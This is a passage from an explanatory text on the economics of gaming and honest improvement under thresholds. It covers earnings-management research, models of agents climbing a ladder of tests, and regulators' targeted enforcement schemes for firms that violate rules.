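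### What happens at the limits of a bonus plan

Bonus plans offer a more direct test of saving and holding back. Many plans pay nothing for profit below a minimum and nothing extra for profit above a maximum. An executive who is past the maximum, or too far below the minimum to reach it, gains nothing from reporting more profit this year, so it makes sense to save some for a later year.

Healy (1984), in *The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions*, found that managers tended to choose accounting adjustments that lowered profit when they were at either limit of their bonus scheme, and adjustments that raised it when they were between the limits.

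Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan (1995), in *Annual Bonus Schemes and the Manipulation of Earnings*, used confidential data on individual executives' bonus plans. They also found that managers lowered profit at the upper limit, but they found no sign that managers did so below the lower limit.

Both studies find that executives hold profit back in good years, but they differ on whether executives who have lost their bonus make a bad year worse. One reason the second effect might be harder to find is that, in the model, an executive 10 million below the target saves only 0.45 million, because lowering next year's target further adds little when it is already easy to beat.

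### Could the jumps be an artefact?

Durtschi and Easton (2005) argue in *Earnings Management?* that researchers may have created the jumps themselves. Many studies divide earnings by share price or market value to compare large and small companies. They show that this scaling affects the shape of the distribution around zero, as does any selection rule that removes more losses than profits. Investors also value profitable and loss-making companies differently, so dividing earnings by price affects the two groups differently. They conclude that the shape of the distribution is not in itself evidence of gaming. Durtschi and Easton (2009) repeat the argument with further evidence.

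Degeorge and colleagues had already warned about one form of the scaling problem. Companies report earnings per share in whole cents. If a researcher divides these figures by share price, zero stays exactly zero but one cent becomes a different number for each company, so observations pile up at zero even if no company has gamed its earnings. Degeorge and colleagues avoided this by leaving earnings per share undivided and dropping the companies with the highest and lowest tenths of share prices. Their study is more open to the selection objection, because most of their data came from a database of companies that analysts follow, and Durtschi and Easton single out studies of such companies.

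Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, reply that Durtschi and Easton showed only how a change of method can make a jump disappear, not that scaling or selection created it. They explain that a company worth 1 billion dollars can shift far more profit than one worth 10 million, so its gaming band is wider in dollars. If a histogram uses the same bar width for both, the bars will be too wide for the small company or too narrow for the large one, and either mismatch blurs the jump.

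Burgstahler and Chuk divided American companies from 1990 to 2009 into four groups by size, with median market values ranging from 7.5 million dollars in the smallest group to nearly 2 billion in the largest. They left earnings unscaled and set the width of the histogram bars in proportion to company size. They found significant jumps in the three larger groups, but the result for the smallest was inconclusive. *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling* reaches the same conclusion by comparing matched pairs of companies, which avoids the selection problem.

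The timing of the jump is even harder to explain as an artefact. In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened American rules on auditing and made chief executives certify their companies' accounts. Burgstahler and Chuk cite research by Gilliam and colleagues in which the jump at zero profit disappeared after the Act, even though the effects of scaling and selection had not changed. Bird, Karolyi and Ruchti (2019), in *Understanding the numbers game*, estimate that the Act reduced earnings management around benchmarks by 36%. It did so by strengthening the deterrents to manipulation, even though the reward for meeting a benchmark grew because investors had less reason to distrust companies that only just met one.

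Degiannakis and colleagues (2023) list taxes and the way earnings move over time as other possible explanations, and note that results can depend on the width of the histogram bars. Durtschi and Easton reasonably ask for evidence beyond the shape of a distribution, and some exists. Roychowdhury (2006), in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, finds signs that managers avoid annual losses by offering temporary discounts, by overproducing (which lowers the reported cost of each item sold) and by cutting discretionary spending. Gies College of Business (2025) describes a survey by Vandenberg, Cade and Gunn in which about 27% of the executives asked directly said that their company had manipulated earnings in the past five years, not counting fraud.

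Gaming is therefore the best explanation for much of the jump, but the jump is a poor measure of how many companies inflate their profits. Yim's (2014) *Mixture and Continuous 'Discontinuity' Hypotheses* shows by simulation that the observed shape can arise when companies move their earnings towards a benchmark from both above and below. The same happens in Degeorge and colleagues' model, where some executives who report exactly zero are hiding a profit.

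### How likely is detection?

About 4% of companies on the main American exchanges correct their published accounts each year. This could mean that every company misstates its earnings and 4% have to correct them, or that only 4% misstate their earnings and all of those have to correct them. To find out which is closer to the truth, some researchers model an executive who decides each year how much to misstate, then adjust the detection probability and the penalty until the model produces corrections like the real ones.

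Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, does this for American chief executives from 2003 to 2010 (GAAP is the American accounting standard). In the model, a chief executive gains from misstatement by leaving while the share price is inflated. Old misstatements unwind as new ones replace them. The estimated chance of detection is 2.95% a year. Over five years it comes to

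1 − (1 − 0.0295)⁵ = 13.9%.

Detection leads to dismissal 15% of the time. The average penalty is 8.53% of the executive's retirement wealth, but it applies on detection according to the paper's abstract and on dismissal according to its introduction. The expected loss over five years is about 1.2% of retirement wealth if the penalty applies on detection and 0.2% if it applies on dismissal. With an expected loss this small, 60% of chief executives in the model misstate earnings at least once.

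These odds are far lower than the 50% chance of detection in the lasting-penalty example. If that chance were 14%, the manager's expected loss would be 2.8 even without discounting, which is less than the gain of 6, so even a perfectly patient manager would do better by gaming.

The estimates depend on how the researcher builds the model. In an earlier version, *Measuring intentional manipulation* (2012), Zakolyukina estimated a 9% probability of detection and a loss of 1.5% of the manager's wealth, but the estimated share of companies that manipulate was similar, at 63%. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues conclude from a different model, in *Is Earnings Management Really Rampant?*, that earnings management is modest. *Earnings Management and Earnings Quality* (2019) rejects the hypothesis that there is no earnings management.

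This disagreement may be partly about what to count. Zakolyukina's 60% is the share of executives who ever misstate, not the size of their misstatements. In the same estimates, misstatement inflates share prices by only 0.77% on average across all chief executives, so misstatement could be both common and small.

Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina (2022), in *Information versus Investment*, estimate a model closer to the one in which an agent faces a threshold every year. Managers receive a reward whenever reported profit reaches the average across companies, and they plan over an unlimited horizon. They discount at a rate of 8.2% a year, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.92. Apart from accounting noise, reported profit is

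true profit + (this year's bias − last year's bias),

where the bias is the total overstatement on the company's books. Keeping last year's bias in place adds nothing to this year's profit. A manager who wants to reach the target by misreporting again has to add more, and one who removes the bias has to report a lower profit.

In this model, missing the target is as bad for the manager as a 3.7% fall in average earnings. The chance of detection is 1.3% a year, and the punishment for detection at the average level of bias is 1.3% of average profits. The expected punishment for one year is therefore about 0.02% of average profits, or roughly a two-hundredth of the reward for reaching the target. The punishment is much larger for larger misstatements, because part of it grows with the square of the bias. The growing bias that these managers would need to keep reaching the target probably restrains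 them more than the risk of detection in any one year.

*Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting* describes how companies can get into this position without planning to. It studies 49 companies that faced enforcement action over their accounts. In about three quarters of the cases, the first misstatement reflected optimism and was not necessarily deliberate. The profits these executives had counted on were then missing from later years, which made the executives more likely to misstate earnings on purpose.

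Terry and colleagues also estimate the model separately for the years before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They find that the Act made detection slightly worse for managers but no more likely. The estimated chance of detection was 1.6% a year before the Act and 1.3% after it, and the number of detected cases changed little.

Much heavier penalties could eliminate misreporting, but managers can also reach a profit target by cutting spending on research, advertising and staff. In the data, this kind of investment was around 2.5% lower in years when companies misreported, so managers appear to use both methods. When Terry and colleagues make misreporting prohibitively costly in their model, managers distort investment much more. Investors then learn less about a company's worth from its reported profits, even though those profits follow the accounting rules, and the average company loses 5.7% of its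 value.

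## When does a farsighted agent improve instead of gaming?

Managers who borrow profits from next year have to make up for them later, and managers who face an auditor risk a penalty. Even when an agent has borrowed nothing and nobody detects the gaming, the agent starts next year with no more true quality than before and has to game again. Improvement takes more effort at first, but some of it lasts.

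Suppose a company tests its interpreters' Japanese every year and pays a bonus of b = 10 to anyone who scores at least T. An interpreter can study, at a cost of m = 0.8 per point, or buy leaked questions and memorise the answers, at a cost of k = 0.7 per point. Both raise the score equally, but the memorised answers are worthless the next year because the test has new questions. Interpreters forget a fifth of their Japanese each year, so the retention factor, ρ, is 0.8. The discount factor, δ, is also 0.8.

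### A ladder of tests

Huang and colleagues model this choice for an agent who faces a whole ladder of tests. Each level n has a threshold Tₙ, and the lowest threshold is zero. A round goes as follows:

1. The agent starts with true quality x and chooses how much to improve and how much to game. The score, z, is x plus both.
2. If z reaches the threshold of the next level, the agent moves up. If z falls below the threshold of the current level, the agent moves down. Anything in between leaves the agent where it is.
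3. The agent receives b(n − 1), where n is the new level, so the lowest level pays nothing and each further level pays b more.
4. Some true quality fades, and the new level adds some. The agent starts the next round with

ρ(x + improvement) + λ(n − 1).

The last term is the level boost, which both honest agents and cheats receive. For example, an interpreter at a higher level may get assignments that offer better practice.

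Nobody in this model detects or punishes gaming. The agent knows all the thresholds and plans over an unlimited horizon. The designer of the ladder wants an agent who never games, reaches the top level and stays there with high true quality.

### The lasting cost of a point

Suppose the interpreter wants to score one point higher every year from now on. Gaming costs k each year. Improvement costs m in the first year and (1 − ρ)m in each later year, to relearn what the interpreter has forgotten. In total, improvement costs

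m + δ(1 − ρ)m/(1 − δ) = (1 − δρ)m/(1 − δ),

which is the same as paying (1 − δρ)m every year. Improvement is therefore cheaper only if (1 − δρ)m is less than k.

Huang and colleagues prove that if (1 − δρ)m is greater than k, the agent never improves, whatever the thresholds and rewards. An extra point of true quality next year can't be worth more than m, because the agent could make that improvement then for m. A point of improvement today leaves ρ points next year, so its future value is at most δρm. If the agent replaces that point of improvement with gaming, this year's score stays the same, and the agent saves m − k now and loses at most δρm later. Under the condition, the saving is larger than the loss, so the agent always does better by gaming.

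With δ = ρ = 0.8, the effective cost of improvement is 0.36m. If m is 1.5, the effective cost is 0.54, and an agent who can game at k = 0.4 will never improve. If m is 0.8, the effective cost is 0.288 and improvement becomes possible, even though gaming costs half as much as improving in any single round and the agent would choose it in a one-off test.

Solving for δ gives the critical discount factor for this choice:

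δ* = (m − k)/(ρm).

With k = 0.4 and ρ = 0.8, δ* is 0.625 when m = 0.8 and about 0.92 when m = 1.5. If k is less than (1 − ρ)m, δ* is above 1 and no amount of patience makes the agent improve, because gaming a point takes less effort than relearning the part of it that fades each year.

Some skills build on themselves, so someone who knows more this year gains more by next year. Huang and colleagues show that the condition then has the same form, with ρ replaced by the most that an extra point today can add to next year's quality. If that figure is 1.1 and δ is 0.8, the effective cost of improvement falls to 0.12m.

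### Knowledge that accumulates and knowledge that fades

The idea that repeated tests can make honest effort worthwhile is older than this model. *Stateful Strategic Regression* (Harris, Heidari and Wu, 2021) studies a student who has one unit of effort to spend in each round of a course. Studying adds 1 to each of the test and homework scores. Copying answers on the test adds 3 to the test score, and looking up answers online adds 3 to the homework score. The teacher chooses how much weight to give each score.

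In a single round, no choice of weights makes the student study. Even if each score counts for half the grade, cheating on either adds 1.5 to the grade and studying adds only 1. But knowledge carries over, so studying adds 1 in this round and 1 in every later round. Studying therefore beats cheating when at least one more round remains. In a three-round course, the student studies in the first two rounds and cheats in the last.

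In Harris and colleagues' model, the student wants the highest total grade, with no discounting or thresholds. Knowledge that carries over never fades, so its benefit accumulates. If only a tenth of what the student learns lasts beyond the current round, but that tenth is permanent, it adds 0.1 in every later round, and studying is the better choice when six or more rounds remain. Harris and colleagues conclude that a long enough course can always make studying worthwhile if the student retains anything.

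If a tenth of the student's knowledge instead survives from each round to the next, the later additions are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, which never add up to the missing 0.5, however long the course is. Retention would have to exceed one third for them to reach it. The condition (1 − δρ)m < k gives the same figure for a perfectly patient student, because raising the grade by a point takes two thirds as much effort by cheating as by studying.

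### What the interpreter does at each threshold

Meeting the central condition makes improvement possible, but whether the agent improves also depends on where the threshold is and how far the agent is from it. Huang and colleagues work this out for a ladder with two levels, and so a single threshold. The table shows the results of applying their formulas to the interpreter, for now without a level boost.

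| Threshold | Does nothing | Games | Improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | never | never | from any quality below 30 |
| 50 | below 27.5 | never | from 27.5 to 50 |
| 65 | below 50.7 | from 50.7 to 57.8 | from 57.8 to 65 |
| 75 | below 60.7 | from 60.7 to 75 | never |

At a threshold of 50, an interpreter who has passed once starts the next year with 40 points. Relearning the missing 10 costs 8, which leaves 2 of the bonus. Gaming those 10 points would cost only 7, but the interpreter would then start the following year with 32 points instead of 40. Making up the 8-point difference would cost 6.4, or 5.12 discounted to the present, which is more than the 1 saved by gaming.

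At a threshold of 65, the yearly upkeep is 13 points, which costs 10.4, more than the bonus, so nobody stays honest for long. An interpreter with 60 points studies the missing 5, starts the next year with 52, games the missing 13 for a profit of 0.9, and then gives up. Studying is better than gaming in the first year only because it brings the interpreter close enough to the threshold to game in the second.

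The gaming band also moves here. With a fixed penalty, managers just short of the threshold were the hardest to deter. At a threshold of 65, the interpreters closest to it study, while those further away game the score. Someone 5 points short can make a lasting improvement with little effort, but for someone 12 points short, the effort would offset nearly the whole bonus.

Two boundaries separate these patterns. The lower one is at

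b[k − (1 − δ)m]/[δ(1 − ρ)mk] = 60.3.

Below the lower boundary, anyone who might consider gaming does better by studying. Above it, some interpreters are close enough to the threshold to game for one year but too far away for studying to be worthwhile. The upper boundary is at b/[(1 − ρ)k] = 71.4, provided m is no more than (1 + δρ)k. If m is larger, the formula is more complicated. Above 71.4, even an interpreter who reached the threshold honestly would be too far below it a year later to game the difference. Extra studying this year would be of no use next year, so gaming is the only worthwhile way to pass.

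### Why retention matters more than patience

Patience and retention affect these boundaries very differently, even though they enter the central condition only as the product δρ.

Raising δ from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the lower boundary from 60.3 to 61.5. Raising ρ from 0.8 to 0.9 instead moves it to 120.5, because ρ determines the upkeep. Staying at the threshold costs (1 − ρ)mT a year, and a rational agent won't spend more than b on it. The highest threshold at which honest upkeep is worthwhile is therefore b/[(1 − ρ)m], or 62.5 here, which does not depend on δ. A more patient interpreter is more willing to invest in reaching the threshold, but the upkeep and the bonus recur together every year, so patience doesn't make staying there worthwhile if the upkeep exceeds the bonus.

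As ρ approaches 1, the upkeep disappears and both boundaries go to infinity, so the region where agents either game or do nothing vanishes. As δ approaches 1, the lower boundary approaches 62.5. Huang and colleagues give the same limit for the upper boundary, but their closed formula gives 71.4 in this example. Both values are finite, so a sufficiently high threshold leads even a perfectly patient agent to game or do nothing.

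### How a level boost can invite gaming

Now suppose that interpreters who pass the test get better assignments, which add λ = 4 points to their Japanese by the following year. An interpreter at 20 points forgets 4 points a year and gains 4. In general, the boost exactly offsets forgetting at a quality of λ/(1 − ρ).

The boost moves all the boundaries up by this amount. The company can now set the threshold as high as 80.3 without any interpreter gaming the score instead of studying. But the boost also creates a new problem for thresholds below 20.

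If the threshold is 15 and an interpreter has 10 points, they study to gain 3.75 points and game the last 1.25. By the next year, they have forgotten a fifth of their 13.75 points and gained 4 from the boost, so they have exactly 15 and pass without any effort. After that, their Japanese rises towards 20 by itself. Studying for the last 1.25 points would have taken more effort than gaming them and brought no further reward, because the boost lifts the interpreter to the threshold anyway.

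An easy test can therefore cause gaming that a harder one would prevent. With the threshold at 25, the boost can no longer keep the interpreter above it, so they make up the whole difference by studying.

### Spacing the thresholds

A ladder can apply the same reasoning at every level. Huang and colleagues place each threshold at the quality where that level's boost exactly offsets forgetting:

Tₙ = λ(n − 1)/(1 − ρ).

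(Their theorem is printed with n, but their discussion and proof use n − 1, which gives the lowest level a threshold of zero, as the model requires.) With λ = 4 and ρ = 0.8, the thresholds are 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. An interpreter who reaches level 3 with 40 points forgets 8 points a year and gains 8, so they can stay there without effort.

Each step up is then a single purchase. Studying 20 points costs 16, once, and pays an extra 10 every year, which is worth 50 at δ = 0.8. The step is worthwhile if

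b/(1 − δ) ≥ mλ/(1 − ρ),

which here requires b to be at least 3.2. Huang and colleagues prove that if the reward is lower than this, no ladder of any design meets the designer's goals. If the reward is high enough and gaming is not too cheap, the agent climbs honestly all the way, however high the designer wants to go. "Not too cheap" here means k of at least 0.38, which is stricter than the central condition's 0.288. Across a wide range of values for δ and ρ, the stricter requirement was never more than about twice the central one.

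If the thresholds are closer together than this, an agent games its way up and relies on the boost to supply the missing quality. If the thresholds are further apart, the agent has to make up part of the loss every year, and the amount it has to make up grows with the level.

Without any boost, the upkeep eventually defeats every ladder. Consider an agent who holds a quality of T at the top. It could let its quality slip once, to ρT, and hold it there instead. This would save (1 − ρ)²mT a year in upkeep. The agent would also lose levels, but no more than one per round, so its lost rewards would be at most b in the first round, 2b in the second, 3b in the third and so on. Adding up both sides with discounting, the agent prefers to slip if

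T > b/[(1 − δ)(1 − ρ)²m].

For the interpreter, this ceiling is about 1,560 points, which is irrelevant for a test out of 100 but would matter on a much longer scale. Retention again has the larger effect, since raising ρ to 0.9 quadruples the ceiling and raising δ to 0.9 doubles it. Honest progress may stop well below the ceiling.

The guarantee of unlimited honest progress depends heavily on how the boost grows. In the main model, it increases by the same amount with every level, so an interpreter at level 6 gains 20 points a year just from being at that level. Huang and colleagues also consider boosts that grow more slowly. If the boost grows without limit, however slowly, a ladder can reach any height. If it levels off at 12 points a year, the guarantee ends at 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 points. Few jobs can offer more learning with every promotion, so a limit like this seems more realistic.

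### Agents who do not plan ahead

Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) study a ladder with less reliable tests in their companion paper, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*. This ladder has no level boost, and chance decides the result. If a score suggests a 90% probability that the agent is good enough, the agent moves up with probability 0.576, stays with probability 0.36 and moves down with probability 0.064.

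The agents in this paper are myopic and would always game if they had a free choice, so the paper compares an agent that never games with one that never improves. Each otherwise does whatever is best for the current round.

When the thresholds rise in small steps, the honest agent spends most of its time at or near the top level. The gaming agent's true quality falls to zero, and the agent stays around the highest level that is still worth gaming for without any true quality. Huang and colleagues prove that if the steps are small enough, the honest agent also does better in the long run, because each round takes little effort and the effort accumulates. The result can fail if gaming has a much lower cost than improvement or if the rewards are very large. In their simulations, larger rewards took both agents to higher levels but narrowed the honest agent's advantage. The main simulation is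 also a fairly easy case for honesty, because the cost of gaming (0.75) is close to the cost of improvement (0.80).

Mixing gaming and improvement can be worse than doing only one or the other. When agents improved only occasionally, the designer's decisions at first became less accurate, because a little true quality let the agents reach more levels and cheat there too.

These results show that an honest habit can be more profitable, but only an agent that looks ahead has a reason to adopt it. The companion paper simulates some farsighted agents under random tests but leaves the theory open. These agents often improved more than they gamed, especially when the steps were small.

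### Four simulated designs

In the ICML paper, Huang and colleagues also use a computer to search for the best ladder. The designer's utility depends on the agents' true quality, whether the test results match it, and how much the designer gives out in rewards. The search covers ladders of two to eight levels, with δ = ρ = 0.8 and a very small boost of 0.01.

All the agents are simulated. Their starting quality follows the distribution of real American credit scores, rescaled to 0–10, but their costs, patience and retention are assumptions. The simulations therefore illustrate the model but do not test whether borrowers behave this way.

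| Case | m | k | Effective cost of improvement | Levels | Reward per level | Top threshold | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.288 | 6 | 1.80 | 10.76 | 630.4 |
| II | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.540 | 7 | 2.51 | 11.92 | 629.9 |
| III | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.288 | 2 | 4.48 | 11.98 | 628.8 |
| IV | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.540 | 8 | 0.63 | 7.98 | 107.9 |

In the first three cases, gaming costs more than the effective cost of improvement, and an agent who starts with nothing reaches the top honestly. The interpreter's costs match Case I, which Huang and colleagues compare to learning a language, where studying is manageable and faking fluency is hard. When both costs are high, as in Case II, the designer has to offer larger rewards.

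Case III is more surprising because gaming costs only half as much as improvement. The designer responds with a single high threshold of 11.98 and a large reward of 4.48. This works because, according to the single-threshold formulas, an agent with no true quality will improve to reach any threshold up to about 15.6 at that reward.

In Case IV, gaming costs less than the effective cost of improvement, so no design can produce honest effort. The agent reaches level 5 of 8 by gaming and stays there. Its true quality comes only from the boost, which cannot raise it above 0.35.

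One further simulation shows how gaming can lead an agent to real quality. The boost is much larger, at 0.8. The gaming cost is 0.365, just above the effective improvement cost of 0.36 but too low for the ladder's guarantee to apply. The agent games its way up all five levels in four rounds. It then repeatedly drops a level and games its way back, while the boost keeps adding to its true quality. By the ninth round, the agent is close enough to the top threshold to make one honest improvement, and it stays at the top after that.

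Agents may still game a lot when the central condition holds. In another set of simulations, with m = 1, k = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, agents who retained 90% of their quality only ever improved. At 70% or 80% retention, the condition still held, but the share of effort that went into improvement settled between 0.1 and 0.4. Huang and colleagues also report bursts of honest improvement at 40% and 50% retention. This is hard to reconcile with their proof, because with these values of m and δ the effective cost of improvement would be 0.68 at 40% retention and 0.60 at 50%, both well above k.

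Letting agents stay at their level after a middling score can reduce gaming when the gaming cost is low. Huang and colleagues compared the ladder that has this rule with one where every agent moves up or down. With a gaming cost of around 0.3 to 0.4 and Case I's other values, all the effort on the stricter ladder was gaming, compared with none on the original. Holding a level honestly is much harder when anyone who misses a promotion drops a level. The designer's utility differed by only about 2% between the two ladders, so a designer who looked only at utility could miss a great deal of gaming.

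### When the designer misjudges the agent

A designer needs to know the agent's patience, retention and costs to set the thresholds, but can't observe them directly and has to estimate them. Huang and colleagues tested what happens when one of these estimates is wrong. They computed the best ladder for the designer's estimates, and agents with Case I's true values then responded to it. The table gives the designer's loss of utility, with the final share of gaming in brackets.

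| Wrong estimate | 30% too low | 10% too low | 10% too high | 30% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retention (ρ) | 0.2% (0%) | 0.4% (0%) | 82.4% (100%) | 81.3% (100%) |
| Patience (δ) | 0.1% (0%) | 0.0% (0%) | 32.8% (28%) | 50.9% (100%) |
| Cost of improvement (m) | 15.2% (99%) | 1.3% (0%) | 0.0% (0%) | 0.0% (0%) |
| Cost of gaming (k) | 0.1% (0%) | 0.0% (0%) | 2.6% (0%) | 12.0% (0%) |
| Level boost (λ) | 0.0% (0%) | 0.0% (0%) | 0.0% (0%) | 0.0% (0%) |

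A designer loses almost nothing by underestimating patience or retention, but much more by overestimating them. Overestimating retention by 10% loses 82% of the utility and leaves agents who only game, while overestimating patience by 10% loses 33%. Errors about the boost are harmless in this case, but this is weak evidence about ladders in general, because the boost here is tiny.

The figures for a 30% overestimate of patience or retention call for some caution. The true value of each is 0.8, so a 30% overestimate would be 1.04, but the model requires both to be below 1. Huang and colleagues do not explain how they handled this. A 10% overestimate is 0.88, which is within the limit.

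A designer who wants high true quality sets the thresholds close to the limit of what the agent will do honestly. If the designer overestimates that limit, the thresholds exceed it and honest upkeep is no longer worthwhile for the agent. Errors in retention are the most dangerous, probably because retention determines the upkeep. A designer who assumes ρ = 0.88 expects agents to lose 12% of their quality each round, but the real agents lose 20%, so the designer underestimates the upkeep effort by two fifths.

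Huang and colleagues recommend cautiously assuming that agents are less patient, forget more and need more effort to improve than the best estimate suggests. Patience is easy to overestimate. Suppose a company correctly judges that its interpreters discount the future by a factor of 0.88 a year but overlooks that one in eleven leaves each year. Their true δ is then 0.8, so the company has overestimated it by 10%, the same error as in the table.

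## Can closer scrutiny after a violation deter gaming when fines are small?

A regulator often cannot fine a firm very much for breaking the rules. Many American states cap fines for environmental violations, at levels such as $5,000 a day. A firm also cannot pay more than it owns, and *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) describes evidence that large corporations put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets. The regulator can still watch the firm more closely after a violation.

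The economist Winston Harrington studied this kind of enforcement in 1988 because American firms seemed to obey pollution rules more often than the fines could explain. Connecticut knew of about 800 violations in an average year but imposed penalties for only 21, averaging $221 each, or less than $6 per known violation.

Some of the firms recorded as compliant were not. Heyes points out that regulators class a firm as compliant unless they have shown otherwise. A 1979 government report estimated that only 3% of the sources officially in full compliance with air pollution limits really were. But even a White House study that found 65% of industrial sources in violation estimated that they were in violation only 11% of the time, so the remaining compliance still needed explaining.

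The earlier model of a lasting penalty assumed that a penalised manager could not game. In Harrington's model, a firm under closer scrutiny can keep breaking the rules, but if it does, it stays under that scrutiny.

### Trusted firms and watched firms

In each round, a firm either complies with a rule, at a cost of c, or violates it and saves the money. Violating is the counterpart of gaming, because a firm whose violation goes unnoticed keeps the same clean record as a firm that complied. The regulator divides firms into a trusted group and a watched group, and inspects the watched firms more often. Firms move between the groups as follows:

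- If an inspector finds a trusted firm in violation, the firm pays a small fine and joins the watched group.
- If an inspector finds a watched firm in violation, the firm pays a larger fine and stays there.
- If an inspector finds a watched firm complying, the firm returns to the trusted group with probability u.
- In every other case, the firm stays where it is.

In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) use this model with inspections that are always accurate, so the detection probability q is the chance of an inspection. That chance is 0.2 for trusted firms and 0.5 for watched ones, and the fines are 50 and 300, respectively. Suppose complying costs 200 and u is 0.9. The expected fine is then 10 for a trusted firm and 150 for a watched one. Both are less than 200, so a myopic firm would never comply.

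A firm that plans ahead has four policies to choose from. Take the policy of complying only while watched, and call its expected discounted cost C_T for a firm that starts in the trusted group and C_W for one that starts in the watched group. At δ = 0.9,

C_T = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8·C_T + 0.2·C_W)

C_W = 200 + 0.9 × (0.45·C_T + 0.55·C_W).

The 0.45 is the chance that an inspector visits (0.5) and the regulator then releases the firm (0.9). Solving the two equations gives the second row of the table, and the same method gives the other rows.

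| Policy | Cost if the firm starts trusted | Cost if the firm starts watched |
|---|---|---|
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Comply only while watched | 599 | 877 |
| Comply only while trusted | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Never comply | 1,000 | 1,500 |

(One table in Cason and Gangadharan's paper labels the second policy as complying only in the trusted group, but their text and formulas have it the right way round.)

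Complying while watched is the firm's best policy, whichever group it is in. In a single round, complying costs the firm 50 more than the expected fine, but it also gives the firm a 45% chance of returning to the trusted group, where its future costs are 277 lower. After discounting, that chance is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 277 = 112, more than the extra 50. Economists call this effect leverage, because the regulator gets more compliance from a fine than the fine would produce by itself.

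Firms therefore comply when they have bad records and violate otherwise. In the long run, a firm with these numbers is in the watched group, and so complies, in 31% of rounds.

### What patience changes

Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, works out the best policy for any compliance cost in a more general version of the model. Writing q₁ and F₁ for the detection probability and fine in the trusted group, and q₂ and F₂ for those in the watched group, a firm always complies if its cost is no more than q₁F₁, which is 10 here. It never complies if its cost is above

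q₂F₂ + δq₂u(q₂F₂ − q₁F₁)/[1 − δ(1 − q₁)].

Between these two limits, it complies only while watched. At δ = 0.9, the upper limit is 352.5. It falls as δ falls, and reaches 200 at the critical discount factor

δ* = 50/103 ≈ 0.49.

A firm with a cost of 200 and a lower δ than this never complies.

If u is 0.1 instead of 0.9, the same calculation gives δ* = 50/47. This is above 1, so no amount of patience makes the firm comply. A watched firm that complies has only a 5% chance of release in each round, so lenient treatment is too remote to make up for the extra 50.

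The lower limit does not depend on δ, so patience never makes a trusted firm comply. Friesen explains that a move to the watched group is no threat to a firm that always complies. Such a firm already pays 200 in every round, so it may as well violate while trusted and go back to paying 200 if an inspector catches it. Closer scrutiny can make an agent comply after a violation, but in this model it does not prevent the first one.

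Unlike in the case of the manager and the auditor, a longer penalty can weaken deterrence here. A firm that complies stays under watch for an average of 2.2 rounds when u = 0.9 and 20 rounds when u = 0.1. If complying costs 100, the firm complies while watched in both cases, and the slower release raises its overall compliance from 31% to 80% of rounds. If complying costs 200, the slower release removes its reason to comply. The regulator does best to release such a firm as slowly as it can while still giving it a reason to comply. At δ = 0.9, the best u is about 0.22, and the firm complies in 64% of rounds.

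Leniency towards trusted firms is also part of the incentive to comply. If the expected fine for a trusted firm rose from 10 to 130, the firm would still violate while trusted, but regaining trust would no longer be worth complying for while watched. Its compliance would fall from 31% to zero. Heyes draws the same conclusion about lawsuits by environmental groups, which could reduce compliance if they target violations that the regulator has deliberately let pass.

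Friesen proposes not inspecting trusted firms at all. These firms violate anyway, so inspecting them only serves to move some into the watched group, which a lottery can do without inspections. In the example, a lottery that picks each trusted firm with probability 0.2 would cut the overall inspection rate from 29% to 15%. Friesen finds that the best scheme of this kind needs fewer inspections than Harrington's, but isn't feasible when the regulator wants a very high rate of compliance or when complying is very costly.

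A regulator that never inspects trusted firms also learns nothing about them. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, study this problem for a monitor that relies on records of past violations while conditions change unobserved. Where the monitor looks determines which violations it records. They find that a monitor that considers only the present gets no value from its historical data.

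### A third group with no way out

Greenberg (1984), in *Avoiding tax avoidance*, adds a harsher threat by sorting taxpayers into three groups. Auditors check the first group fairly often and move any cheat they find to the second, which they rarely audit. A taxpayer who is audited there and found honest returns to the first group, but one caught cheating goes to the third, where everyone is audited every year and nobody can leave. Greenberg shows that if taxpayers are patient enough, this scheme can reduce evasion to as low a level as the authorities like on a given budget.

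The scheme works because audits are rare. Someone in the second group waits a long time for the audit that would release them, and stays honest in the meantime for fear of being moved to the third group, which in theory remains empty.

Suppose the regulator inspects firms with probability 0.2 in the first group and 0.05 in the second, and always releases a second-group firm that it finds complying. It inspects the third group every round, and the fine in the second and third groups is 300. With a compliance cost of 200 and a discount factor δ of 0.99, a firm violates in the first group and complies in the second. It complies in 80% of rounds, although the regulator inspects it in only 8%. The firm must be very patient for this to work, since the critical discount factor is about 0.988.

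Cason and Gangadharan point out that the scheme fails if inspectors sometimes mistake a compliant firm for a violator. Such mistakes eventually put every firm in the third group, and the regulator then has to inspect all of them in every round.

How quickly compliant firms reach the third group depends on the error rate. If one inspection in ten wrongly reports a violation, a compliant firm in the second group has a 0.5% chance per round of moving to the third. After some 26 rounds, about a tenth of all firms will be there. Because the regulator inspects those firms every round, its overall inspection rate will have risen from about 8% to 17%, and it will keep rising.

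Mistakes do much less harm under Harrington's two-group scheme because a firm can always leave the watched group by complying. With the same error rate, a watched firm that complies sometimes pays a fine it doesn't deserve and waits a little longer to leave. For the firm with a cost of 200, this raises the critical discount factor from 0.49 to 0.60, but the scheme still works for most patient firms.

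Firms also break rules by accident, for example when a storage tank leaks without anyone noticing. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford, 2008) adds such accidents to Harrington's model and lets firms report them in return for more lenient treatment later. The promise of leniency leads firms to find and disclose more accidents, but under reasonable conditions it can also reduce deliberate compliance. One likely reason is that a firm that can earn leniency by reporting accidents has less need to earn it by obeying the rules.

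### Students as firms

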